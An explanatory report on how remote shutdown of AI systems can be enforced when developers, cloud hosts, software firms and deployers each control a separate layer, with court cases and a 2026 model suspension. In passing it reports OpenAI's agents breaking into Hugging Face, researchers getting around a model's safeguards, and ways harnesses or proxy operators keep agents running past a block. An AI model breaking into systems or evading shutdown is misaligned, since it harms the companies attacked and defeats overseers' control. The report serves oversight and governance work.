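# Enforcing the remote shutdown of AI systems that several companies run together

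## What it takes to shut down an AI system that several parties run

A remote shutdown uses a command, a cancelled password or a cut connection to stop an AI system without anyone touching the machine it runs on. A company that trains its own model, runs it on its own computers and uses it in its own offices can do this alone. For many AI products, though, one company trains the model, another runs it, a third builds a product on it and a fourth uses that product, and each can stop only the part it controls. Very powerful AI systems also run across many computers, as Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), so they can't be shut down by unplugging one machine.

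The question became pressing in 2026. In June, a US export-control order against foreign users led Anthropic to withdraw two Claude models from everybody because it could not tell American users from others, as Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* recounts. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two members of Congress then introduced a kill-switch bill and complained, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, that the government was forced to use export law "awkwardly" in June.

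### The parties and their switches

A hospital, for example, might buy a scheduling agent from a software firm. The agent reads requests from the wards, looks for free slots, books appointments and messages patients. It uses a large language model, which a developer (the organisation that trained the model) offers through a cloud host (the company whose computers run it). The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use.

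The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer set during training. The weights do nothing until a computer loads them and runs the calculation that turns an input text into an output text. This calculation is called inference, and every answer requires a new run of it. The software firm never holds the weights. Its program sends each question to the host through an API, an interface through which one program requests work from another, and the host's computers send back the answer. Each question is sent with a credential, a digital key that identifies the account to charge and that the host can cancel.

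An agent is a model together with a program that calls it repeatedly and carries out what its output asks for. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) likewise describes agentic systems as agents that rely on an AI model for interpretation and reasoning. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Perez (2026), draws the distinction that matters most for stopping an agent, between the model's request and the program's action. When a model is asked to send an email, it only produces a request, and a program with access to the account sends the email. In the hospital, the model might output a line of text asking to move a scan from Tuesday to Thursday. The firm's program makes the change, using its credential for the hospital's appointment system.

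A layer is any part of such a deployment that someone controls separately. The layers are the chip, data centre, hosting service, model, application, agent and device. In the hospital example, four parties control most of these layers between them.

| Party | Controls | Sees | Can switch off | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital (deployer) | The appointment system, the staff's devices, the accounts the agent uses | Wrong bookings and patients who miss scans | The agent's access to the appointment system | The agent's program and the model, for every other customer |
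| Software firm | The agent's program and the server it runs on | Each step the program takes | The program | The model, and any message already on its way |
| Host | The computers that hold the weights, and the API | Which account sent requests, and when | The firm's account, or all inference with the model | The program, which may call a different model |
| Developer | The weights and the terms of their use | The model's behaviour in tests, and totals from the host | The host's licence to offer the model | The host's copy, until the host removes it |

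The organizations that first see an AI system cause harm cannot shut it down for everyone. Perez points out that hospitals, banks and airlines encounter the harm before the model's developer does. But they cannot inspect the model, and a hospital that suspends its own use gains no say over whether the system keeps running elsewhere. The host can shut off the model for thousands of customers, but it does not directly see the harm in places like hospital wards.

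Some switches are outside the four parties' control. Perez counts at least six sites where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Export controls restrict who may acquire the chips, but they do not stop a chip that is already running. Cutting the electricity would also cut off the host's other customers, and may corrupt the logs that investigators need afterwards. Different parties can also hold different permissions at a single site. If the software firm rented its server, the server's owner could turn it off, but the firm would still have the right to start the program on another one. Perez concludes that the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop part of an agentic system, but none can stop all of it.

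A switch-holder is a party with the technical means to stop a given layer. The shutdown path is the full chain of people, permissions and technical steps from the decision to stop to the moment the last running copy stops. For the scheduling agent, it might lead from a ward manager who notices double bookings to the hospital's IT department, then to the firm's support desk, then to the host. These people may not agree on whose job it is to stop the agent. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* raises the question of who shuts down AI that comes inside a company's ordinary business software, the vendor or the customer's chief information officer.

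### Five things that "shutdown" can mean

In calls for a "kill switch," the one term covers several acts that differ in what they stop and what they break. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that has not become law, lists stopping inference separately from ending users' access and from suspending a single account. For the hospital, it is useful to distinguish five acts.

Blocking one account is the mildest form of shutdown. The host cancels a credential and stops answering requests that use it. This is a targeted shutdown, which stops only identified accounts, copies, devices or functions. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early catalogue of measures for developers whose released models turn out to be dangerous, distinguishes blocklists, which stop only what they name, from allowlists, which stop everything except what they name. With an allowlist,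 a company can cut off the general public but keep the system running for an ambulance service. The catalogue also notes that paying customers are easy to identify, but the people who use those customers' products are not. The hospital example has the same difficulty, because the host's customer is the software firm and the host may not be able to identify the hospital.

Disabling a function removes one of the agent's abilities but leaves the agent running. The hospital might let the agent propose appointments but allow only a clerk to enter them. O'Brien and colleagues list several such measures, including limits on the tools a model can use and filters on its output. Patients still need appointments when something goes wrong with the software, so a hospital should often try this first.

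Stopping inference means that the host's computers no longer produce output from the model, for one customer or for all, but the agent's program keeps running. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compares the model to an actor and the surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, to the stage and the script. If one model drops out, he told USA Today in a report that the *Arizona Daily Star* carried as *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, the harness can replace it with another company's model. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, a security executive advises businesses to line up alternative models so that a sudden shutdown does not halt their work. This is sensible advice for a hospital, but if the program switches models automatically to keep the scheduler working through an outage, it will also keep a faulty scheduler working after its model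 has been stopped.

Ending a running agent therefore means stopping the program, its scheduled tasks and its access to other systems. Perez is fairly confident that this can work, because the program is conventional software and ordinary measures, such as cancelling a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, will stop it whatever the model produces. Nguyen is much more pessimistic. He said in the same *Arizona Daily Star* report that a harness needs only 20 to 30 lines of code and can run anywhere, so only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that it stops. Nguyen's view fits a program that nobody can locate. Perez's fits the scheduler, because the software firm knows where it runs, and a stray copy could not move appointments in the hospital's system once the hospital had cancelled every credential the agent could use.

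An operator that can shut down an agent in principle may still be unprepared to do it. ITPro reports that Kiteworks, a software company, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. The survey comes from a vendor, and some of those organisations may have a method that works but that nobody has tried. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises keeping the agent's program, its supporting infrastructure and the inference service separate where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Operators can then cut the links between them in an emergency. The NCSC also warns, according to Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*, that stopping the agent's own processes may not be enough, and that operators may need to restrict its network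 access and break its connection to the model.

The most extensive option is a blanket shutdown, which withdraws every copy and stops a model or service for everyone. It is complete only when no computer still runs the weights. This is relatively straightforward technically while the copies are in data centres, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), but becomes much harder once a system has spread to personal computers. Shutting down a local copy requires remote access to the device and a user who does not disable that access, as Mondaq notes. For open weights, which anyone can download and run, O'Brien and colleagues regard their own measures as largely unenforceable. Withdrawal is also the option most likely to hurt bystanders, because it can break the applications that customers have built on the model. In some industries, they warn, this may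 lead to deaths or serious economic harm.

None of the five reverses what the agent has already done. Messages have reached patients, and the appointment system holds the new dates. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has passed a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so someone has to find out whether it is still pending. A hospital would have to check its bookings in the same way.

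### Reach, identify, compel, confirm

A shutdown is enforceable only if someone can reach the running system, identify what to stop, compel or persuade whoever controls it, and confirm that it stopped. Any of these conditions can fail while the other three hold. Suppose the developer learns that a scheduling agent is putting urgent scans at the back of the queue, and it wants the agent stopped tonight.

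In the first hypothetical case, the agent runs on tablets at the nurses' stations. The developer had licensed a smaller model for them so that booking could continue when the network failed. Each tablet sends an hourly status report but accepts software changes only through a cable. The firm has every tablet's serial number, the hospital has agreed to the shutdown, and the next hourly report would show whether it had worked. But the firm lacks reach, because the tablets accept no remote commands. Somebody has to walk round the wards with a cable, so the shutdown is no longer remote.

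Suppose the agent is back on the firm's server, where it serves eighty hospitals through one shared credential. The developer has a sample of the bad output that doesn't identify the hospital, and neither the host nor the firm has kept usage records (logs of which account used a model, when, from where and for what) that would trace it. The host is willing to cancel the credential, could do so in a minute, and would see the traffic fall to zero. But it cannot single out the agent responsible, so it has to cut off all eighty hospitals or none. Anthropic's withdrawal in June was a similar case. The remedy has to be in place beforehand. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises businesses, in IT Brew, to inventory their agents and give each agent workload its own identity, so that an administrator can revoke access for one without affecting the rest.

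Forcing a shutdown can fail even when everyone knows which agent is at fault. The firm could shut down the hospital's scheduler with a typed command and prove from its logs that it had done so. But the hospital's managers think that a night without a scheduler would do more harm than the fault, and the firm sides with its customer. The developer has a contract only with the host. It can ask the host to stop inference for the firm, but the scheduler then calls another company's model. No law or standard that Perez surveyed obliges firms that share a deployment to cooperate in stopping it. Persuasion sometimes works, but the shutdown then lasts only as long as everyone agrees to it. When the Conficker worm spread across the world's computers from late 2008, antivirus vendors, domain registries and service providers volunteered to contain it together. One participant, whom Perez quotes, recalled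 that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

Finally, suppose that everybody cooperates. The firm shuts down the right server before midnight and tells the hospital that the agent is off. By morning, three more scans have moved. The changes may come from instructions that the agent issued before the stop and that were waiting in a queue, or from a second copy of the program that the firm's systems restarted automatically. The log that would show which was on the server and was lost in the shutdown. Without it, nobody can work out the run-on time, which is how long a system keeps operating after someone has decided to stop it, or tell whether it has ended. Gulf News warns that a dashboard showing no activity proves little, because connected services may still be working through earlier instructions. According to Perez, the EU's AI Act doesn't require anyone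 to confirm that a system has stopped running. Until someone can confirm it, the hospital has to rely on the firm's assurance, and its clerks have to check every booking by hand.

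## Mapping who can stop the system and who holds the records

A company can map each deployment to find out, before an emergency, which of these four conditions it would fail. For each layer, the map lists who can stop it and who has the records that show what to stop.

The map is easiest to draw starting from the harm and working back towards the model. The scheduling agent causes harm by changing bookings, so the hospital's first entry is the appointment system and the credential that lets the agent write to it. The next entries are the agent's program, the server it runs on, the account it uses to call the model, the API, and the computers that hold the weights. For each entry, the hospital records who can stop it, how to reach that person at night, what records they keep and for how long, and whether a contract obliges them to help. An answer of "nobody" or "we don't know" is still useful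 if the hospital gets it early enough to act on it.

Besides usage records, the map should cover activation records, which list each device, licence or copy that somebody switched on, who did it and where. Usage records matter more for a model in a data centre, but activation records may be the only ones available for a thousand tablets, because a tablet that works offline stores its usage records only on the device.

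Investigators also need to be able to match the records to each other. Suppose that at 14:02 the agent rescheduled a scan. The hospital's log records the agent's credential, the software firm's log records the hospital and a session number, and the host's log records the firm's account and a request number. If the firm saved the request number with the session number, the three organizations can trace the change to a single request. Otherwise, the host can find only many requests from the same account at about that time. The map should therefore also list the identifier that each record uses.

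### Six common arrangements

Who can stop a system, and who can see what it did, depends mostly on how the customer gets the model.

| Arrangement | Who can stop it | Who holds the records | Who sees neither usage nor activation records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer, by account or for everyone; deployer, for its own use | Developer (usage, by customer account); deployer (its own users) | The owner of any computers that the developer rents |
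| Developer's model sold through a cloud | Host, by account or for everyone; deployer, for its own use | Host (accounts, times, volumes); deployer (prompts and outputs, if it turned logging on) | Usually the developer, apart from totals |
| Private or disconnected government installation | The agency, its contractor, and any cloud company that runs the installation | The agency and its contractors | Developer |
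| Open weights on rented servers | Tenant; host, by shutting down the server | Tenant (usage, if it keeps any); host (rental and billing) | Developer |
| Model on a device | The device's owner; the maker or app vendor, if it kept a remote connection | Maker or app vendor (activation); the device itself (usage) | Developer, if it only licensed the weights |
| Access through a reseller | Reseller, by customer; developer or host, by cutting off the whole reseller | Reseller (customers' names); developer or host (usage under the reseller's name) | Usually the developer, if the reseller buys through a cloud |

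A developer that sells its own service is in the best position, since it runs the API and keeps the logs. But its customer is the software firm, not the hospital. OpenAI has asked firms that build on its API to attach a scrambled code for each of their users, so that it can tell one abusive user from the rest of a firm's traffic. If the software firm doesn't send these codes, OpenAI, like the host, can only cut off all eighty hospitals or none.

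When a tenant runs an open-weight model on a rented server, the host knows who pays for the server, how many chips it has and how heavily they are used, but generally not which model is running. The host can shut down the server, along with anything else the tenant runs there, but the tenant can copy the weights to a competing host's server the same day. The developer of the weights cannot shut the model down and may know only how many people downloaded it. Some clouds also run open models themselves and sell access as a ready-made service. Those cases belong with the cloud arrangement on the map, because the host controls inference and can refuse requests from one account.

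When an AI system runs on a device, whoever manages the device controls the shutdown. A hospital's IT department may be able to delete an app from every tablet remotely. The app's vendor may be able to disable it through an update or by letting its licence expire. An activation record can establish that somebody started tablet 412 in March, but it can't rule out that someone has since copied the model file to another machine.

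Resellers buy access in bulk under their own account and sell it on. An honest reseller knows its customers and can cut off just one, so the developer needs a contact there and a contract that requires the reseller to act. A proxy service can use the same arrangement to hide its customers. Its operator opens many accounts, spreads each customer's requests across them so that no account looks unusual, and opens a new account whenever the developer cancels one. The developer's records are then accurate but nearly useless for a targeted shutdown, because no account corresponds to a single customer.

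### What cloud hosts pass on to developers

If a model runs at a cloud company, its developer often can't look up what the model did for a customer such as a hospital. Amazon's 2025 documentation explains how this works on Bedrock, the company's service for renting models. The developer delivers the model, and Amazon copies it into accounts that only its Bedrock team operates. Developers cannot enter those accounts, so they cannot see the logs, prompts or outputs.

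Amazon did not keep the prompts and outputs by default either. Customers could turn on logging, which saved the text to their own storage. Anthropic advised customers on Bedrock and on Google's equivalent, Vertex AI, to keep at least thirty days of these logs, and said this gave neither the cloud company nor Anthropic access to the content. In the hospital example, the only full transcript of the agent's requests might therefore be in the software firm's storage, and only if the firm had turned logging on.

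Amazon checked for abuse with automated classifiers that sort requests and answers by type of harm. It said that it might share anonymised classifier results with the developers, but not the text of the requests and answers. A developer could therefore learn that a certain kind of misuse was rising on Bedrock, but not which account was responsible. Amazon reserved for itself the power to ask a customer to explain its use, and to suspend the customer if it got no satisfactory answer. Anthropic required first-time Bedrock customers to describe their intended use, but a description given at sign-up doesn't show what the account did later.

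At Microsoft, which company held a customer's usage records depended on the model. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models on its own computers and said that customers' prompts and outputs were not available to OpenAI. Microsoft could store them for up to thirty days so that its own staff could review them for abuse, though approved customers could have this turned off. When Microsoft began to offer Claude in November 2025, customers paid through Microsoft, but Anthropic processed the requests under its own data terms. Such terms vary between models and change with new releases, so whoever draws the map should record the date they checked them.

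Under zero-retention terms, a developer discards prompts and outputs once it has sent the answer, even on its own service, with some exceptions, such as when the law requires it to keep them. It normally still records the account, time and volume of use for billing. The developer can still cancel the account within minutes, but it can't read the agent's past requests.

Confidential computing hides the text from the host while the model is running. The chip keeps the data encrypted in memory, and before sending anything, the customer can demand an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what software it is running. The host's engineers then can't read the prompts, even with full control of the building. The host can still see that a machine is busy and which account rents it, and can still turn it off, but it loses much of its ability to judge whether it should.

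### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, two American courts considered what power a developer keeps over a model inside a government's own systems. The US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national-security users, since March 2025. It got the model through Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the Department used the model.

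In autumn 2025 the Department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier from national-security systems, or might use emergency production law to compel it to supply the model without restrictions. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he made formal on 3 March.

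The government's technical case was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He also warned that the model might contain hidden backdoors or degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. In a later declaration, he added that Anthropic's leaders had told the Department in December that the Department would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to one of the company's red lines. This would have given Anthropic a say over what the contract allowed but would not have stopped a running model, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

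Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, replied that the company cannot access, alter or shut down the model after handing it to the Department or its main contractor. Anthropic also cannot see the Department's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement rather than patch it like ordinary software, and the cloud providers and the Department test the replacement before it goes into operation.

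Judge Rita Lin accepted this account in her 27 August ruling on summary judgment, a procedure for settling a case without a trial when there is no real dispute about the important facts. The government had submitted nothing to show how Anthropic could disable a deployed model, and by then it had backed away from the claim. The finding therefore rests on an executive's sworn statement that the government did not rebut, not on a technical inspection. It is still fairly strong evidence, because the Department had the systems in its possession and good reason to look for a remote switch. The Department told the court that it was auditing its Anthropic technology for intrusions, and it did not claim to have found any.

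The government could also cut off its own access without Anthropic's help. According to the District Court for the Northern District of California, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude on the day of the President's order. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for agencies, and managers at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks. The Department of War gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks, which suggests that finding and replacing a model takes much longer than locking users out.

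The Department also had to find out from others where the model was, so it asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports. A contractor may now have to trace and report direct and indirect uses of the products in its government work, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Those contractors are mapping their use of the products after the event, under a legal order.

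Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a proper chance to respond. She also held that the designation did not fit the statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. In her view, an open disagreement over contract terms is not covert sabotage. She pointed out that the day after Hegseth made the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about the contract, saying "we are very close here".

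But Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and challenges to that designation go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The court upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block tasks the Department considered authorised (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). At the hearing in May, he had said that "the model is still unpredictable" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic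 Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

The majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This appears to be the incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Judge Lin also describes. She noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The incident is no evidence of a remote switch, but it is better evidence for the majority's narrower point that a developer's training decisions can leave a customer without an answer when it needs one.

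Neither ruling supports the claim that Anthropic could turn off the Pentagon's model remotely. The courts differed on the law. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions, but they read the statute before them as covering manipulation by anyone, whatever their motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this statute also required malicious intent.

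Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the second statute allows the Department to exclude Anthropic from its contracts. According to Mondaq, the California injunction still blocks the broader designation.

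Unlike the other maps, a map of such an installation needs an entry for who supplies the next version of the model and who can refuse to install it. Anthropic writes the new version, and the Department does not dispute that the Department decides whether to deploy it. This separation also makes the system less safe, because if Claude Gov began to do harm inside a classified system, Anthropic would not see it and could not stop it. Only the government and its contractors could shut it down.

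### Why the records stay apart, and how to connect them

Secrecy explains the split in the Pentagon's case. Elsewhere, the reasons are privacy, confidentiality and competition. The scheduling agent's prompts contain patients' names, and privacy law limits what a hospital's suppliers may pass on and for what purpose. Cloud customers also pay for confidentiality, and a software firm may have chosen the cloud version so that the developer would not see its traffic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell their own models alongside those of other developers, so a developer and its host would each find the other's customer list valuable. Rival developers that swapped such lists could also breach competition law.

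Most of these objections are strongest when they concern the text of prompts, which a shutdown often doesn't require. The host needs to know which account or copy to stop and whether it is still running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. They would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers report and enforce rules. The proposal is appealing partly because a host can do much of this with facts it already has, such as who is paying and how much computing they use. But the paper focuses mainly on very large AI projects, and a faulty scheduling agent uses too little computing to stand out on a bill.

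The remedy closest to their proposal is a customer identity check, like the one a bank makes before opening an account. Egan and Heim suggested such checks for cloud companies in 2023, and in January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. Identity checks are the best available tool for open-weight models on rented servers, where the host rents to the tenant with no developer in between. But they cover only the host's direct customer. A reseller can pass the check and then sell to anybody, and a tenant who fails it can look for a less careful host.

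Shared account identifiers let the host block a single customer of the software firm. The firm gives each hospital a code and sends it with every request, and both the host and the firm log it. If the agent at one hospital goes wrong, the firm can ask the host to block that code without revealing the hospital's name. With these codes, the host could have stopped one scheduler and left the other seventy-nine running. But the codes have to be hard to guess. If a firm makes them by scrambling email addresses with a standard formula, anyone with a list of addresses can run the same formula and match the results. A proxy operator can also get around a block by giving one customer a new code every hour.

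An agent identifier identifies the agent itself, not the account behind it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes such labels so that people and services that deal with an AI system can tell which one it is and look up information about it. The hospital's appointment system could record the label with every change. Clerks would then have a list of bookings to check, and the firm would know which agent to stop. A hostile agent will not label itself honestly, so the labels protect the hospital only if its system rejects agents without a valid label. This allowlist will sometimes block an agent that a ward needs.

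If companies don't trust each other with customers' names, a neutral party could keep the list that matches codes to customers. It would reveal an entry only under conditions agreed in advance, such as a request from two of the companies or a court order. This addresses the commercial objection better than the other options here, but it creates a database that would be a target for theft, and somebody has to pay for staff to be on call around the clock. An intelligence agency is unlikely to put its records there.

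A more modest remedy is for the host to send the developer abuse notices that leave out the content but say what kind of misuse it found, when, how serious it was and what the host did about it. Amazon's anonymised results were a start, but a developer cannot act against an account it cannot identify. If the notices included a code for the account, the developer could see that three warnings concerned the same customer, or ask the host to stop that customer. The developer would still have to trust the host's classifier, because it could not read the prompts to check for false alarms.

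For the hospital's scheduler, shared codes and content-free notices probably offer the most benefit for the effort, since they need only small changes to logs that the firm and the host already keep. Neither would help with a proxy operator who is determined to hide, or with an offline tablet in a cupboard. A code is useful only if the company that receives it is willing to act on it, so the hospital and the firm should get that promise into their contracts before anything goes wrong.

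## Shutting down when someone else holds the records

Codes and notices of this kind help only if somebody set them up before the emergency. Without them, a host or developer can still stop the system, because doing so requires control of the computers but not knowledge of the customers. It can choose a blanket shutdown, a blocklist built from outside evidence, an allowlist, or an order to the party that has the records. Depending on its choice, it will cut off harmless users, miss dangerous ones, or lose time while another company looks up the names.

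### Four choices and when each is right

A blanket shutdown is usually the fastest choice because nobody has to identify the users. It is right when one missed account could do enormous damage, or when the fault is in the model and affects every user. A host may also impose one for an hour while it prepares a narrower shutdown. A blanket shutdown of the scheduling agent would leave eighty hospitals booking scans by hand.

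A blocklist can start from evidence the switch-holder did not collect itself, such as a victim's logs, a police report, a newspaper investigation or a patient's complaint that names the hospital. It suits cases where the dangerous users are few, each does limited harm, and they can't easily come back under another name. It is a poor choice against a proxy operator who opens new accounts every day, because every new account works until someone reports it.

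An allowlist blocks each new account until somebody vouches for it. This is the better choice when dangerous users can open accounts faster than the host can find them, provided that legitimate users can prove who they are quickly, though some won't manage it in time. The host also needs a reliable register to check users against, and often another organisation keeps it.

The remaining choice is to make the record-holder identify the account involved. A court or regulator can order it to do so, or the host can rely on a contract. For example, the host might send the software firm the time and type of the harmful requests and get back the hospital's account code. This option is suitable when the records are good and stopping the harm isn't urgent. It fails if the record-holder is slow, abroad or involved in the misuse, or if its records lack the information needed to identify the account.

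### An illustrative example with 10,000 accounts

Suppose 10,000 accounts use a model and 20 of them are dangerous, but the host doesn't know which. These numbers are invented.

A blanket shutdown stops all 20 dangerous accounts and cuts off all 9,980 harmless ones. A blocklist that catches 80% of the dangerous accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones leaves 4 dangerous accounts running and cuts off about 100 harmless ones. About six in every seven accounts it blocks are harmless, because harmless accounts are so much more common. An allowlist that omits 5% of the harmless accounts and admits 5% of the dangerous ones leaves 1 dangerous account running and cuts off 499 harmless ones.

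To compare these results, the host has to decide how bad it is to miss a dangerous account. If missing one does H times as much harm as wrongly cutting off one harmless account, the total harm, measured in wrongful cutoffs, is 20H for doing nothing, about 100 + 4H for the blocklist, 499 + H for the allowlist and 9,980 for the blanket shutdown.

| Choice | Dangerous accounts left | Harmless accounts cut off | Cost at H = 3 | Cost at H = 50 | Cost at H = 1,000 | Cost at H = 20,000 |
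|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 0 | **60** | 1,000 | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| Blocklist | 4 | about 100 | 112 | **300** | 4,100 | 80,100 |
| Allowlist | 1 | 499 | 502 | 549 | **1,499** | 20,499 |
| Blanket shutdown | 0 | 9,980 | 9,980 | 9,980 | 9,980 | **9,980** |

The blocklist is better than doing nothing once H passes about 6, the allowlist is better than the blocklist from about 133, and the blanket shutdown is best only above about 9,500. A blocklist is probably enough if the dangerous accounts are sending junk mail, but H could easily be above 9,500 if any of them might help to black out a city.

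An order to the record-holder limits how long the mistakes last. If harm is counted per day and H is 50, the blocklist does about 300 units of harm a day, or 4,200 over a fortnight. If the record-holder names the right 20 accounts after two days, the host can restore its harmless customers and block the 4 accounts it had missed, which limits the total to about 600. The host should therefore send the order at once in almost every case, and use H to decide what to do while it waits.

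The calculation assumes that every missed account adds the same harm, which is wrong if the 20 accounts belong to one group that needs only one of them. The host then has to stop all 20. If its errors are independent, the blocklist has about a 1% chance of doing so and the allowlist about 36%. The blocklist is then never the best choice, and the blanket shutdown becomes the best one when the group could do about 15,000 units of harm in total, compared with about 190,000 when each account acts alone.

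One of the 9,980 harmless accounts may belong to a student, and another to the software firm, which serves eighty hospitals. A host that knows nothing else about its customers can at least identify accounts that large and call their owners first.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from two models that Anthropic had released on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic turned both off for everybody. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

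On 11 June Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its hosts, told officials that its researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called the administration. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) says it is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests at the government's request.

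Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not comply. A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Users therefore kept access for about nine hours after the call, or a little over four and a half hours after the letter.

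The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It did not order a shutdown. Americans could still lawfully use both models, and Anthropic chose how to comply.

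Anthropic could not complete the shutdown alone. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had launched Fable 5 both on a platform that Anthropic operates and on Bedrock, where Amazon runs the models (AWS, 2026). Anthropic therefore asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) includes a copy of Amazon's notice about the revocation, timestamped 1:26 a.m. on 13 June. If the clock was set to universal time, that was 9:26 p.m. on 12 June in Washington. Amazon cooperated, so it is not known how Anthropic would have enforced the request if Amazon had refused.

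In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic gave only one reason for cutting off everyone, "to ensure compliance". Commentators inferred that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote this in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* on 15 June, and The Next Web (2026) gave the same explanation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) attributes a similar explanation to Anthropic's announcement, but the statement of 12 June does not contain it. Anthropic confirmed the inference on 30 June, writing that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". This is the company's own account, and no outsider appears to have tested whether it could have kept some American customers connected.

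The explanation is still convincing, because even Anthropic's unusually full records didn't show which users were foreigners. Customers who wanted Fable 5 on Bedrock had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days and could have staff review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). With earlier Claude models, that text had stayed with Amazon. But a prompt about a spreadsheet does not reveal its author's citizenship, and the author's location would not have settled the matter, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States.

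Even a passport check would have misclassified some users. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations Lutnick relied on do not count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons, so an Indian engineer with a green card could keep using the model while a colleague on a work visa could not. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) stresses another difficulty, that many users had no account with Anthropic and reached the model through an employer's internal tools or an automated agent. Their employers might have known who was a foreign person, but Anthropic would have had to ask thousands of employers on a Friday night.

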